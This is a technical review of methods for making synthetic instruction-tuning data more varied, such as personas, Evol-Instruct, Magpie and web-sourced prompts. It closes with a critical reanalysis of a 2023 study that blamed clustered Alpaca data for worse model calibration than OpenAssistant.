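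*Magpie* (2024) also presents a t-SNE plot in which its instructions cover the areas of Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, but such a plot is weak evidence of coverage. *WildChat* reports a better test, which fine-tunes Llama 2 7B to predict the opening prompts of one dataset and then measures the probability it gives to prompts from another. Apart from models trained on the target dataset itself, the model trained on WildChat was the best at predicting prompts from OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, and close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat is much larger than those datasets, which may have helped.

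### Unnatural Instructions

Early synthetic datasets were not all narrow. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) built *Unnatural Instructions* from 15 seeds, fewer than a tenth as many as Self-Instruct used. They took the seeds from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language-processing tasks with human-written instructions, and divided them into five groups of three.

Each prompt gave text-davinci-002 one group of three seed examples, and the model wrote a fourth, with an instruction, an input and any limits on the answer. To encourage unusual tasks, the sampling settings excluded only the least likely tokens. The model then wrote the output in a separate step, always choosing the most likely next token to make it accurate. The filter removed incomplete examples and exact duplicates, but not paraphrases. This left 68,478 examples, about 13,700 for each group of seeds.

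The researchers sorted 200 random examples by hand and found 117 kinds of task, from sentiment analysis to identifying a recipe from a list of ingredients. Of these kinds, 85 appeared only once in the 200 examples. The Good–Turing rule uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance of seeing something new, which gives about a 43% chance that the next example would have been a new kind of task. The full dataset must therefore contain many more than 117 kinds. Only 113 of the 200 examples were entirely correct, a rate similar to that of Self-Instruct.

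Honovich and colleagues compared their synthetic dataset with Super-NaturalInstructions by drawing 10,000 random pairs of examples from each and measuring the similarity within each pair using BERTScore, which matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other. The synthetic pairs tended to be less alike. The paper's introduction describes the synthetic dataset as having more diverse instructions, but the comparison used only the inputs, such as the review to classify or the passage to summarise, so it shows that the model wrote more varied inputs but doesn't show whether the tasks were more varied.

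They then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 examples from each dataset, with the same settings. A third version added paraphrases of the synthetic instructions. Scores are out of 100:

| Test | Super-NaturalInstructions (64,000) | Unnatural Instructions (64,000) | With paraphrases (240,670) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0, held-out tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
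| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, as questions | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry (basic language skills) | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The human data had a clear advantage only on its own test set, where the format was familiar. On the other test sets, paraphrases brought the largest gains, though they contain no new tasks. Some of the gain might come from the extra examples, but on LMentry the paraphrases also helped when the datasets were the same size. Varied wording can therefore help even when the tasks stay the same.

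A smaller experiment casts some doubt on how much diverse seeds matter. Honovich and colleagues trained separate models on 2,000 examples from each group of seeds. Models trained on four of the groups scored between 46.0 and 46.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions, and the model trained on the fifth scored 41.9. Training on a mixture of all five gave a score of 46.1, no better than most of the single groups. However, the seeds and the test all came from the same collection.

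### TarGEN and the human originals

In *TarGEN*, Gupta, Scaria and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT recreate eight datasets from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, without showing it any of the original examples. ChatGPT first listed settings, such as a book review or a film script, and wrote sentences or passages to fit them. It used these to produce examples with the required labels, then checked the labels and corrected some.

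In most of the eight datasets, the synthetic texts had more varied embeddings than the originals. Since the tasks are the same in both versions, the difference comes from the topics. ChatGPT had a list of settings to spread its examples over, while Gupta and colleagues point out that crowd workers often follow patterns in the instructions they receive. The comparison is between a pipeline built for variety and human datasets built to test particular skills.

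The evidence on vocabulary is weaker. Gupta and colleagues report an average increase of 25%, but two of the eight datasets had lower counts than the originals (38% lower for RTE and 24% lower for BoolQ). Without CommitmentBank, a small dataset whose count rose from 6,400 to 16,600, the average increase is only 6%. The counts are also implausibly high for vocabularies. The original BoolQ's count of 251,800 would mean about 59 new words for each of 4,299 passages. The counts may be sums of separate counts for each text, in which case longer texts would raise them.

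Five small models trained on the synthetic versions scored between 1.1 and 1.7 points higher on average on the original test sets. A larger T5 model that learned all eight tasks together gained 4.7 points. But correcting the labels improved that model's results by 5.9% on average, so accurate labels could account for the whole gain.

Gupta and colleagues also estimated how much each input helps a model predict the label, where a lower value means a harder example. In three datasets, the original values bunched around zero, while the synthetic ones were more spread out and generally positive. By this measure, the synthetic examples vary more in difficulty but are probably easier on average, although Gupta and colleagues present them as at least as hard as the originals.

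### Topic, task, wording and difficulty

These studies measured different kinds of variety in different parts of the data:

| Study | Mainly measures | Metric | Network or model | Sample | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | topic | mean cosine distance | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 10,000 | instructions |
| Yang and colleagues | topic | mean cosine distance, NovelSum | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | instructions with responses |
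| Wang, Shen and colleagues | effect on weights | log-determinant | Llama 7B | up to 50,000 | responses, given instructions |
| Lu and colleagues | topic and task | share of tags | ChatGPT | whole dataset | instructions |
| *From Real to Synthetic* | wording | lexical diversity | – | 10,000 | – |
| Honovich and colleagues | topic | BERTScore | DeBERTa | 10,000 pairs | inputs |
| Gupta and colleagues | topic | cosine similarity | SentenceBERT | pairs within each dataset | task examples |

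WildChat's mean cosine distance of 0.93 and ShareGPT's of 0.656 can't show which log is more diverse, because they come from different networks and different parts of the data.

A dataset can also be broad in one way and narrow in another. WildChat has a very high average distance, but in a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 61.9% were requests for assistance or creative writing, while only 6.7% were about coding and 6.1% about maths. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user messages as toxic, compared with 0.01% of Alpaca's instructions and none of Dolly's, so some of the extra variety in user logs is material that developers may not want to train on.

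A high mean distance can hide clusters in human data as well. WildChat's users often pasted in jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules, and many were exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times, equal to nearly 1% of the number of conversations. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Even if all the copies of each prompt were identical, they would lower the mean distance by only about 0.00002.

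Very large synthetic datasets have the same problem. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes about 1.08 billion instructions created by filling in 4.3 million templates with details from web documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but that is still about 970,000 instructions. New templates also become rarer as the dataset grows. The number of distinct templates rises with the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates.

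## Ways to make synthetic instructions more varied

Developers can make synthetic instructions more varied by changing the seeds, the model that writes the instructions, the material in its prompts, the request itself or the filter. Most studies of these methods change several of these at once, and many don't report both the diversity of the data and the performance of a model trained on it. This makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from variety.

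### Replacing weak seeds

SeDi-Instruct, a pipeline from Kim and colleagues, starts with the 175 seeds of Self-Instruct and puts three in each prompt. Each seed has a score, which is the share of new instructions from its prompts that pass the filter. For example, a seed with 21 passes out of 25 has a score of 0.84, and if its next prompt yields five instructions and four pass, the score becomes 25/30, or 0.83. Each result counts toward the scores of all three seeds in the prompt, since a repeat can't be traced to one seed.

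Kim and colleagues train the student model while the pipeline is still generating data. Every ten training steps, they pick the batch with the largest gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the examples affect the model's weights. They then replace the lowest-scoring seeds with instructions from this batch that differ enough from the current seeds. A large gradient norm may mean that a task is unfamiliar to the model, but a wrong answer can also cause one.

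The low-scoring seeds include sorting a list (0.624) and writing a regular expression (0.618), while explaining thunder (0.809) and writing a recommendation letter (0.801) score higher. The filter uses ROUGE-L, and a sorting task can be worded in far fewer ways than a request for a letter, so the score partly reflects variety in wording. Dropping the lowest-scoring seeds could therefore remove whole types of task, but doing so did no obvious harm to the student model's technical skills. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the student scored 49.3 in science and technology, compared with 47.5 after training on ordinary self-instruct data. Its humanities score was lower, at 49.8 compared with 51.0.

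The overall gain was small. Llama 3 8B averaged 46.9 on four benchmarks after training on 30,164 SeDi-Instruct examples, compared with 46.1 for the same number of self-instruct examples. Kim and colleagues report an improvement of 5.2%, but this is the average of four relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. The gap was about two points when a weaker model generated the data. Kim and colleagues give no diversity score for the finished dataset, and the comparison also changes the filter and the make-up of the training batches. The clearest benefit is that the pipeline needs 36% fewer calls to the teacher model, mainly because its filter is looser.

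### Changing the model that writes the instructions

The choice of generator affects variety even when the seeds stay the same. Roy and colleagues found 828 different verb-noun pairs in the 15,000 instructions generated by Llama 2 7B, but only 467 in the same number generated by Mistral 7B.

Tuned models repeat themselves more than base models, so Zhu and colleagues use both in their method, BARE. The base model is given three examples and drafts a new one. The tuned model then improves each draft separately, with instructions to keep its concept but make it more realistic and correct. This second step hardly changed the average similarity of the data, so the final set was about as varied as the base model's drafts.

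To test the data, they generated 1,000 school maths problems with each method, fine-tuned a small Llama model on them, and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K:

| Drafts by | Improved by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (no extra training) | – | 21.8 |
| tuned Llama 70B | – | 17.8 |
| base Llama 70B | – | 22.4 |
| tuned model | tuned Llama 70B | 25.4 |
| base Llama 70B | tuned Llama 70B | 29.8 |
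| tuned model | GPT-4o | 30.8 |
| base Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 35.8 |

Zhu and colleagues give the 29.8 as 32.8 in one place. Having the tuned Llama improve a tuned model's drafts added 7.6 points, and switching to base drafts added another 4.4. The gain therefore seems to come more from better examples than from more varied ones. With only 500 questions, the 4.4-point gap could be chance, but a gap of 5.0 points also appeared with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, BARE with the 70B Llama pair did no better than the tuned model alone. BARE also needs two model calls for every example.

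*Think Less, Label Better* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for questions about telecommunications. The average similarity between questions was 0.35 when a base model wrote them and 0.65 when a tuned model did, though the base model was also larger (14 billion parameters versus 8 billion).

Cui and Wang (2023), in *Ada-Instruct*, fine-tune the generator instead of showing it examples in a prompt. They take ten examples of a task, such as coding problems, and train an open model on the instructions alone:

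$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction. The loss is computed on the instructions, whereas ordinary instruction tuning computes it only on the responses. Training on ten examples for up to 40 passes could easily make the model memorise them, so Cui and Wang stop while the loss is still between 0.2 and 0.4. The model then writes thousands of new instructions, ChatGPT answers them, and a student model trains on the pairs.

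Cui and Wang compared this with self-instruct, using the same ten examples and 10,000 training pairs for each method. The students were 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Code Llama families:

| Test | Before training | Self-instruct | Ada-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 43.3 | 47.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 28.7 | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 3.9 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
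| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 71.4 | 75.5 |

Ada-Instruct's instructions were also less alike than those from self-instruct when Cui and Wang compared 10,000 random pairs with BERTScore. The difference in length was more visible, as self-instruct never produced a coding instruction of more than 100 tokens, even with GPT-4o as the teacher, while Ada-Instruct matched the lengths in the real test. But length explains only a small part of the gain. A student trained on 5,000 Ada-Instruct examples of under 90 tokens scored 57.9 on HumanEval, compared with 61.0 for one trained on 5,000 examples of any length.

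*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move a model's diversity towards that of the training data, whether the model starts out less diverse or more diverse. This would help to explain why fine-tuning the generator works in Ada-Instruct. However, Ada-Instruct produces variety within one kind of task, so a general dataset would need a set of examples, and perhaps a generator, for each kind.

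### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imaginary person, such as "a PR manager". Developers put a different persona in each prompt and ask the model for an instruction this person might give. PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written personas, makes this easy to do on a large scale.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of such instructions with two human-written ones. The compression ratio measures how much a file shrinks when a program compresses it, and repetitive text shrinks more. Lower numbers mean more diversity in every column:

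| Instructions | Written by | Compression ratio | Repeated long phrases | Similarity (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots | people | 2.47 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Dolly | people | 2.58 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| PersonaHub | model with personas | 2.84 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | model with personas | 3.20 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

The persona sets did worse on every metric. Text length affects metrics like these and may account for some of the gap. The table also has no model-written set without personas, so personas may have helped, but not enough to match human-written instructions.

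A second experiment did make that comparison, but for answers. Kambhatla and colleagues gave two models 100 creative-writing requests from Dolly, with and without personas. For DeepSeek-V3, personas lowered the compression ratio from 2.36 to 2.27, but the BERTScore similarity stayed at 0.58. The personas made the wording more varied, but apparently not the meaning. Simply limiting each answer to about the length of a human one lowered the ratio almost as much, to 2.29.

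More detailed personas barely helped. Adding "with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to the PR manager persona made little difference to any metric. Longer requests also made answers from detailed and simple personas more alike, which suggests that a detailed task overrides the persona.

Using personas to generate maths problems has the same weakness. With personas, the average similarity of GPT-4o's problems fell from 0.427 to 0.308, about as low as the base model's, but Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to "flavor text". For example, a problem about a baker and a problem about a pilot can both require calculating 12 times 7.

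### Topics and source texts

A list of topics steers the model towards subjects it would otherwise rarely choose, as the list of settings did in TarGEN. But someone has to write or check the list, which Zhu and colleagues see as an obstacle to using such methods on a large scale. Lingo and Chhajer avoid a fixed list by adapting the prompt during generation to direct each new batch towards subjects the earlier ones missed.

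Web pages supply both topics and details. WebR, from Jiang and colleagues, uses each page in one of two ways. In some examples, the instruction includes the page, and a model writes a request to rework it, for instance into a short summary in a given style, then carries out the request. In the others, the model infers what request the page would answer well, writes its own answer, then uses the page to correct and complete that answer. In both cases, half the requests concern only part of a page.

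Jiang and colleagues tested the data on Llama 3 8B, with 100,000 examples from each source. The scores are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks:

| Instructions | Responses by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | Llama 3 70B | 24.2 |
| WebR | Llama 3 70B | 28.2 |
| Magpie | GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 |
| mixture of earlier datasets | GPT-4o-mini | 31.3 |
| WebR | GPT-4o-mini | 33.7 |

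WebR beat Magpie by about four points, whichever model wrote the responses. Diversity is unlikely to be the main reason, because the two datasets had almost the same mean cosine distance. WebR's instructions may be harder or closer to the benchmarks, and correcting some answers against the web page also helped a little. On the smallest student model tested (1.5 billion parameters), WebR did slightly worse than the mixture.

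Generating the GPT-4o-mini version of the WebR data cost $38.57, including $4.88 for having the model infer a persona for each page's author. Without personas, the average score fell only from 28.4 to 28.3 on three instruction-following benchmarks, and from 52.4 to 52.0 on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

A single text can also yield more varied questions if a model reads it in several ways. Li, Lu and Zhao (2025), in *SELF-FOVEATE*, have a model extract names and facts from a passage and write a question with each one as its answer. The model also combines facts from different parts of the passage into questions that require all of them, and turns metaphors and other rhetorical devices into questions. A final step replaces questions that can't be answered from the passage.

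On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the questions were more varied than those from Self-QA, a method that asks for questions in a single step. A diversity score based on Self-BLEU, where higher is better, rose from 0.593 to 0.665. The embedding-based score, which measures variety in meaning, rose much less, from 0.838 to 0.851. Questions by crowd workers scored 0.695 and 0.840, so their wording was more varied but their embeddings were not.

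Accuracy improved more, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 49.0% of the SQuAD test questions correctly after training on the Self-Foveate data, compared with 38.4% for Self-QA. When the developers left out any one of the three kinds of question, accuracy fell to between 26% and 34%, below Self-QA. Such a large drop is hard to explain by lost variety alone, and a smaller dataset may have contributed. The method calls a model many times per passage, and Li and colleagues say the cost of processing large collections with commercial models is substantial.

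### Rewriting a seed

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which rewrites each instruction several times. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reproduces its prompts. Four of them develop the existing task by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, or requiring several steps of reasoning. A fifth is used to generate a new instruction in the same domain that is "even more rare".

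The seed "Sort the given list ascendingly" shows how this differs from persona prompting. These outputs are invented, but they follow the two methods:

| Evol-Instruct | Persona prompting |
|---|---|
| *Add a constraint:* Sort the list in ascending order, but put negative numbers last. | *A nurse:* Put these patients' temperatures in order, lowest first. |
| *Add reasoning:* Do the same, and explain each swap you make. | *A landlord:* List these flats from the cheapest to the most expensive. |
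| *Write something rarer:* Find the fewest swaps that would turn one list into another. | *A historian:* Arrange these battles from earliest to latest. |

The persona prompts produce three new subjects, but the task is still sorting. Embeddings would probably place the three instructions far apart, which would raise a diversity score. The first two Evol-Instruct rewrites keep the subject and only make the same task more demanding. Only the request for something rarer produces a new problem. A persona prompt without the seed might add more variety, since the nurse could then ask about something other than sorting.

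Repeated rewriting can also produce far-fetched tasks. Cui and Wang call such instructions unnatural and give an example in which a program must filter words by letter and length, replace each vowel with the next one, keep the word order, and exclude any word containing a number. On CommonsenseQA, a model trained on 250,000 Evol-Instruct examples scored 64.0, below the self-instruct student's 71.4. The student had an advantage because its data was modelled on the test, but the result does show that making instructions harder doesn't make up for a lack of suitable ones. On HumanEval, where added constraints make more sense, a model trained on a coding version of Evol-Instruct scored 64.0, almost as high as Ada-Instruct, though the Evol-Instruct model used 78,000 examples.

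The rewriting rules also need adjusting for each field. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that asking for a faster algorithm suits code but not ordinary chat. It proposes that the model read each instruction, list ways to make it harder, carry out a plan, and check the result for anything unreasonable.

*WizardLM* reports that human judges preferred Evol-Instruct's instructions to human-written ones. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B averaged 20.4 after training on Evol-Instruct and 10.6 after training on Alpaca. However, ChatGPT wrote the responses in Evol-Instruct, while the older text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, so the gap can't be credited to the instructions.

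### Asking for nothing, or for several answers

*Magpie* generates instructions without asking the model for them. It gives a chat model only the markers that open the user's turn, and the model continues the text with a question that a user might ask. Magpie then adds the markers that open the assistant's turn, and the same model answers.

It is a little surprising that this works, because tuning on responses alone does not train a model to write the user's turn. The ability may survive from pretraining, or some developers may include the user's turns in the loss. Magpie needs no seeds or commercial model, but students trained on its data are worse at following precise constraints. With Llama 3 70B's responses, the Magpie student passed 33.8% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of instructions such as word limits, compared with 39.5% for WildChat and 41.4% for WebR. Perhaps chat models rarely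 generate instructions that set such limits.

Another approach is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Verbalized Sampling* to counter narrow output, which they attribute to annotators' preference for familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then having a program pick one at random according to those probabilities. This takes advantage of GPT-4o being far better at describing a distribution than at sampling from one.

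Asking for the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking for all possible answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked simply and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues also found that having GPT-4o list several items in one call made its output more varied. Average similarity fell from 0.574 to 0.363 for emails and from 0.427 to 0.347 for maths problems. Asking for each new maths problem to differ from the earlier ones helped less, lowering similarity to 0.398. Neither method reliably produced better student models than ordinary sampling.

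### Filtering by meaning

Ada-Instruct replaces the ROUGE-L rule with embeddings and drops any new instruction that is too close in meaning to an earlier one, so the request for a verse about foliage would probably no longer pass. Lingo and Chhajer similarly store embeddings across calls, and also have the model discard its most predictable ideas. They report that these filters, together with the changing prompts, eliminated repeats between early and late batches.

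A strict limit on similarity would also reject some useful instructions, such as maths problems that have similar embeddings but need different methods. Filtering costs money too, because the developer has already paid for every rejected instruction.

SeDi-Instruct instead accepts more near-copies but separates them during training. It sorts the instructions into as many groups as there are examples in a batch, then builds each batch by taking one instruction from each group. With 16 examples per batch, it reduces each instruction to four numbers and groups the instructions by the signs of those numbers, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Near-copies usually land in the same group, so they rarely appear in the same batch. But the student still trains on all of them, and the dataset as a whole is no more varied.

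There is little evidence that a better filter improves the student model. Cui and Wang did not test their filter separately. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs and found that removing near-duplicates raised WebR's average on the three instruction-following benchmarks from 27.6 to 28.4. But their filter compares short runs of words, so the result is only weak evidence about filters that use embeddings.

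### Where open recipes get their prompts

Some developers publish their full recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, and these recipes draw on several of the sources above. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses PersonaHub personas to generate some of its instructions, and these were the most repetitive of the four sets that Kambhatla and colleagues compared. The data for the institute's later model, OLMo 3, also includes WildChat material, while the Polish PLLuM developers relied largely on hand-written data.

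Jiang and colleagues found some support for mixing sources. They replaced half of WebR's 100,000 examples with examples from their mixture of earlier datasets, which included both human and synthetic instructions. GPT-4o-mini still wrote the responses. The fine-tuned model's average score rose from 33.7 with WebR alone to 35.6, compared with 31.3 for a model trained on the mixture alone.

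## The effect on calibration: Alpaca against OpenAssistant

Most comparisons so far measure how often a model is right or how often a judge prefers its answers. Instruction data can also change a model's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match its chances of being right. The claim that clustered synthetic data harms calibration goes back to a 2023 study that compared Alpaca with OpenAssistant.

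### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it picks. If a multiple-choice question has four options, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to B and 0.1 to each of the others, it picks B with a confidence of 0.7. This is separate from any doubt expressed in the reply, which can open with "I'm not sure, but" even though the model assigned each of those words a probability close to 1.

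Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate at which answers are right. In a perfectly calibrated model, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the correct one and $\hat{p}$ is the confidence.

No test has enough questions to check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins, usually ten of equal width. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

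$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are right. The accuracy of the first 60 is 0.75, which is 0.15 below their confidence, and the accuracy of the other 40 is 0.5, which matches theirs. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

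This model is overconfident, but the ECE doesn't show that. If it had given the 60 answers a confidence of 0.6 and still got 45 right, it would have been underconfident, with the same ECE of 0.09. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guesses at random among four options with a confidence of 0.25 has an ECE of about zero. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets all its history questions right but only 60% of an equal number of law questions, its ECE is zero. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a wildly wrong prediction may barely affect it. In a test of 100 answers, one wrong answer with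 a confidence of 0.99 can add at most about 0.01.

### How the study worked

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked calibration from pretraining to reinforcement learning. (A different Zhu worked on BARE.) They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the base model Stanford used for Alpaca.

One training set came from Alpaca and the other from OpenAssistant. The OpenAssistant set included every English single-turn conversation, about 11,000 pairs. The datasets were then cut to the same size, so the Alpaca model saw only about a fifth of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. Each model trained for three epochs with a batch size of 128, which makes about 86 weight updates per epoch and 258 in total.

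Zhu and colleagues trained on each dataset in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. LoRA leaves them fixed and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$W$ is an original $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$, here 32, sets the strength of the correction. In LLaMA 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, as in this study, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536. Zhu and colleagues added such a pair to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which makes about 4.2 million trainable numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's size.

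They measured ECE with ten bins on three tests:

| Test | Material | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | the Pile, a large collection of English text for pretraining | the token that really comes next at a random point |
| Fact generation | Wikipedia passages with marked names of people, places and things | the first token of the name |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | the letter of the correct option |

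In the fact test, the model might have to continue "Lima is the capital of". Zhu and colleagues checked only the first token of "Peru" because a model that gets the start of a name right will usually get the rest. Each test began with a short instruction, such as "Finish this sentence:", and the MMLU questions came after five solved examples.

All three tests score a single token, so none measures calibration on the free-form answers of several sentences that most of the training pairs teach.

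### What happened to ECE

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most on every test, and OpenAssistant harmed it less. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one epoch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had become better at following the instructions in the test. ECE rose quickly in later epochs, and the improvement was lost. In almost all the runs, calibration got worse with more training.

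ECE can rise because a model becomes more confident or because it gets more answers wrong. Accuracy stayed fairly stable in this study, which suggests that higher confidence caused the rise. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 45.0% on MMLU after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 43.3% after fine-tuning on OpenAssistant. Alpaca's worse calibration is therefore unlikely to result from worse answers, at least on MMLU.

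LoRA limited the harm to calibration on all three tests. Further epochs often raised the ECE of LoRA models by only about 0.001, while the fully fine-tuned models got visibly worse. On MMLU, the LoRA model trained on Alpaca became better calibrated than the original LLaMA in its first epoch, much as the OpenAssistant model had. The same clustered data can therefore improve or harm calibration, depending on the fine-tuning method.

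The two training methods differed in more than the number of weights they changed, though:

| Setting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable numbers | about 6.7 billion | about 4.2 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Warm-up | 3% of updates | 100 updates |
| Decline after warm-up | cosine | linear |

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and during warm-up it rises gradually from near zero. If the LoRA runs also used 11,000 pairs, their warm-up lasted longer than the first epoch, whereas full fine-tuning reached its highest rate after about eight updates. The slower warm-up may partly explain LoRA's early improvement. It explains LoRA's flat results in the later epochs less well, because the learning rate had reached its peak by then.

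Reinforcement learning did little further harm to calibration. Zhu and colleagues started with the model that had completed three epochs on Alpaca. They trained a second LLaMA to predict how GPT-4 had ranked a public collection of answers to Alpaca's instructions, written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML. This second model then scored the first model's answers. After three more epochs of training to earn higher scores, the first model's ECE hadn't changed significantly.

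However, this stage also used LoRA, which had already been shown to do little harm to calibration, and the model was poorly calibrated to begin with. The result doesn't show how reinforcement learning that updates all the weights would affect a well-calibrated model. GPT-4 also ranked the answers, a task usually done by people.

### The case for clustering as the cause

Zhu and colleagues "presume" that the gap between the datasets is related to diversity, though they say this is mostly intuition. OpenAssistant's examples struck them as personal or emotional, while Alpaca's instructions seemed much more homogeneous.

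The researchers embedded the responses from both datasets with a network called MPNet and plotted them with t-SNE. OpenAssistant's points were spread more evenly, while Alpaca's formed dense groups. They think these groups formed because the teacher model wrote many instructions with similar format and content for each of Alpaca's 175 seed tasks, and that fine-tuning on such a clustered dataset made calibration worse.

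But the plot shows responses, while the explanation is about instructions. "Is this film review positive or negative?" and "What charge does a proton have?" are unrelated instructions, yet both can have the response "Positive". Conversely, two requests for the same kind of poem can lead to very different poems. Alpaca's responses are short, which makes them more likely to coincide, so they could form dense groups even if its instructions were as varied as OpenAssistant's. A t-SNE plot can also exaggerate clusters, and Zhu and colleagues give no measure based on the original distances.

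The account of the seeds is also too simple, because each new task in Alpaca came from a prompt with three seeds, not one. Cutting the dataset to 11,000 examples would also have removed at least one member of most isolated pairs of near-duplicates, though broad groups of similar tasks would remain.

OpenAssistant may still be the more diverse dataset overall. Its vocabulary is somewhat more varied than Alpaca's, and its second release also did better on the score based on gradients. But the 11,000 pairs in this study may not have that advantage, at least in their instructions. The full collection has at most 14,338 conversation trees with any replies, in many languages. If each single-turn conversation is an opening prompt with one reply, 11,000 English pairs could all have different prompts only if more than three-quarters of those trees were in English, which is unlikely because Spanish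 is also very common in the dataset. Many prompts probably appear several times with different replies, which would mean the OpenAssistant set had fewer distinct instructions than the Alpaca set.

Zhu and colleagues also draw on their results from pretraining. They tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Larger models were generally better calibrated. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which they tested at many points in its training, calibration on facts and MMLU mostly improved as training went on. (On MMLU, the Pythia models barely did better than chance. The larger ones had a lower ECE because they were less confident in their poor answers.)

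Longer training improved calibration when the data was a huge, diverse corpus and harmed it when the data was a small instruction dataset. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect that larger and more diverse instruction data would improve calibration. But the two cases differ in repetition as well as diversity. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, mostly new to it, while the fine-tuned models trained on the same 11,000 responses three times. A model can assign a response a probability close to 1 because it has already trained on it, however varied the dataset is.

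### What else differed between the datasets

The two training sets had the same number of pairs, but they differed in several ways that could affect ECE without any clustering.

Text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's responses, and people wrote OpenAssistant's. A model's prose tends to be more predictable than a person's. Suppose, with exaggerated numbers, that a well-trained model could predict the next word of Alpaca's responses 90% of the time and of OpenAssistant's 60% of the time. A model fine-tuned on Alpaca would learn to give its top choice a probability of about 0.9. If it did the same on Wikipedia but was right only 60% of the time, its ECE would be 0.3. All three tests consist largely of text that people wrote, so OpenAssistant's responses are also closer to the test material.

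Several replies to the same prompt would also limit the model's confidence. If three volunteers answer a question and each starts with a different word, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of those words a probability of one third. Each Alpaca instruction has one response, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of that response approaches 1. Repeated prompts could therefore give OpenAssistant an advantage in calibration even though they make its instructions less diverse. A dataset designer who wanted this benefit would collect more answers to each instruction.

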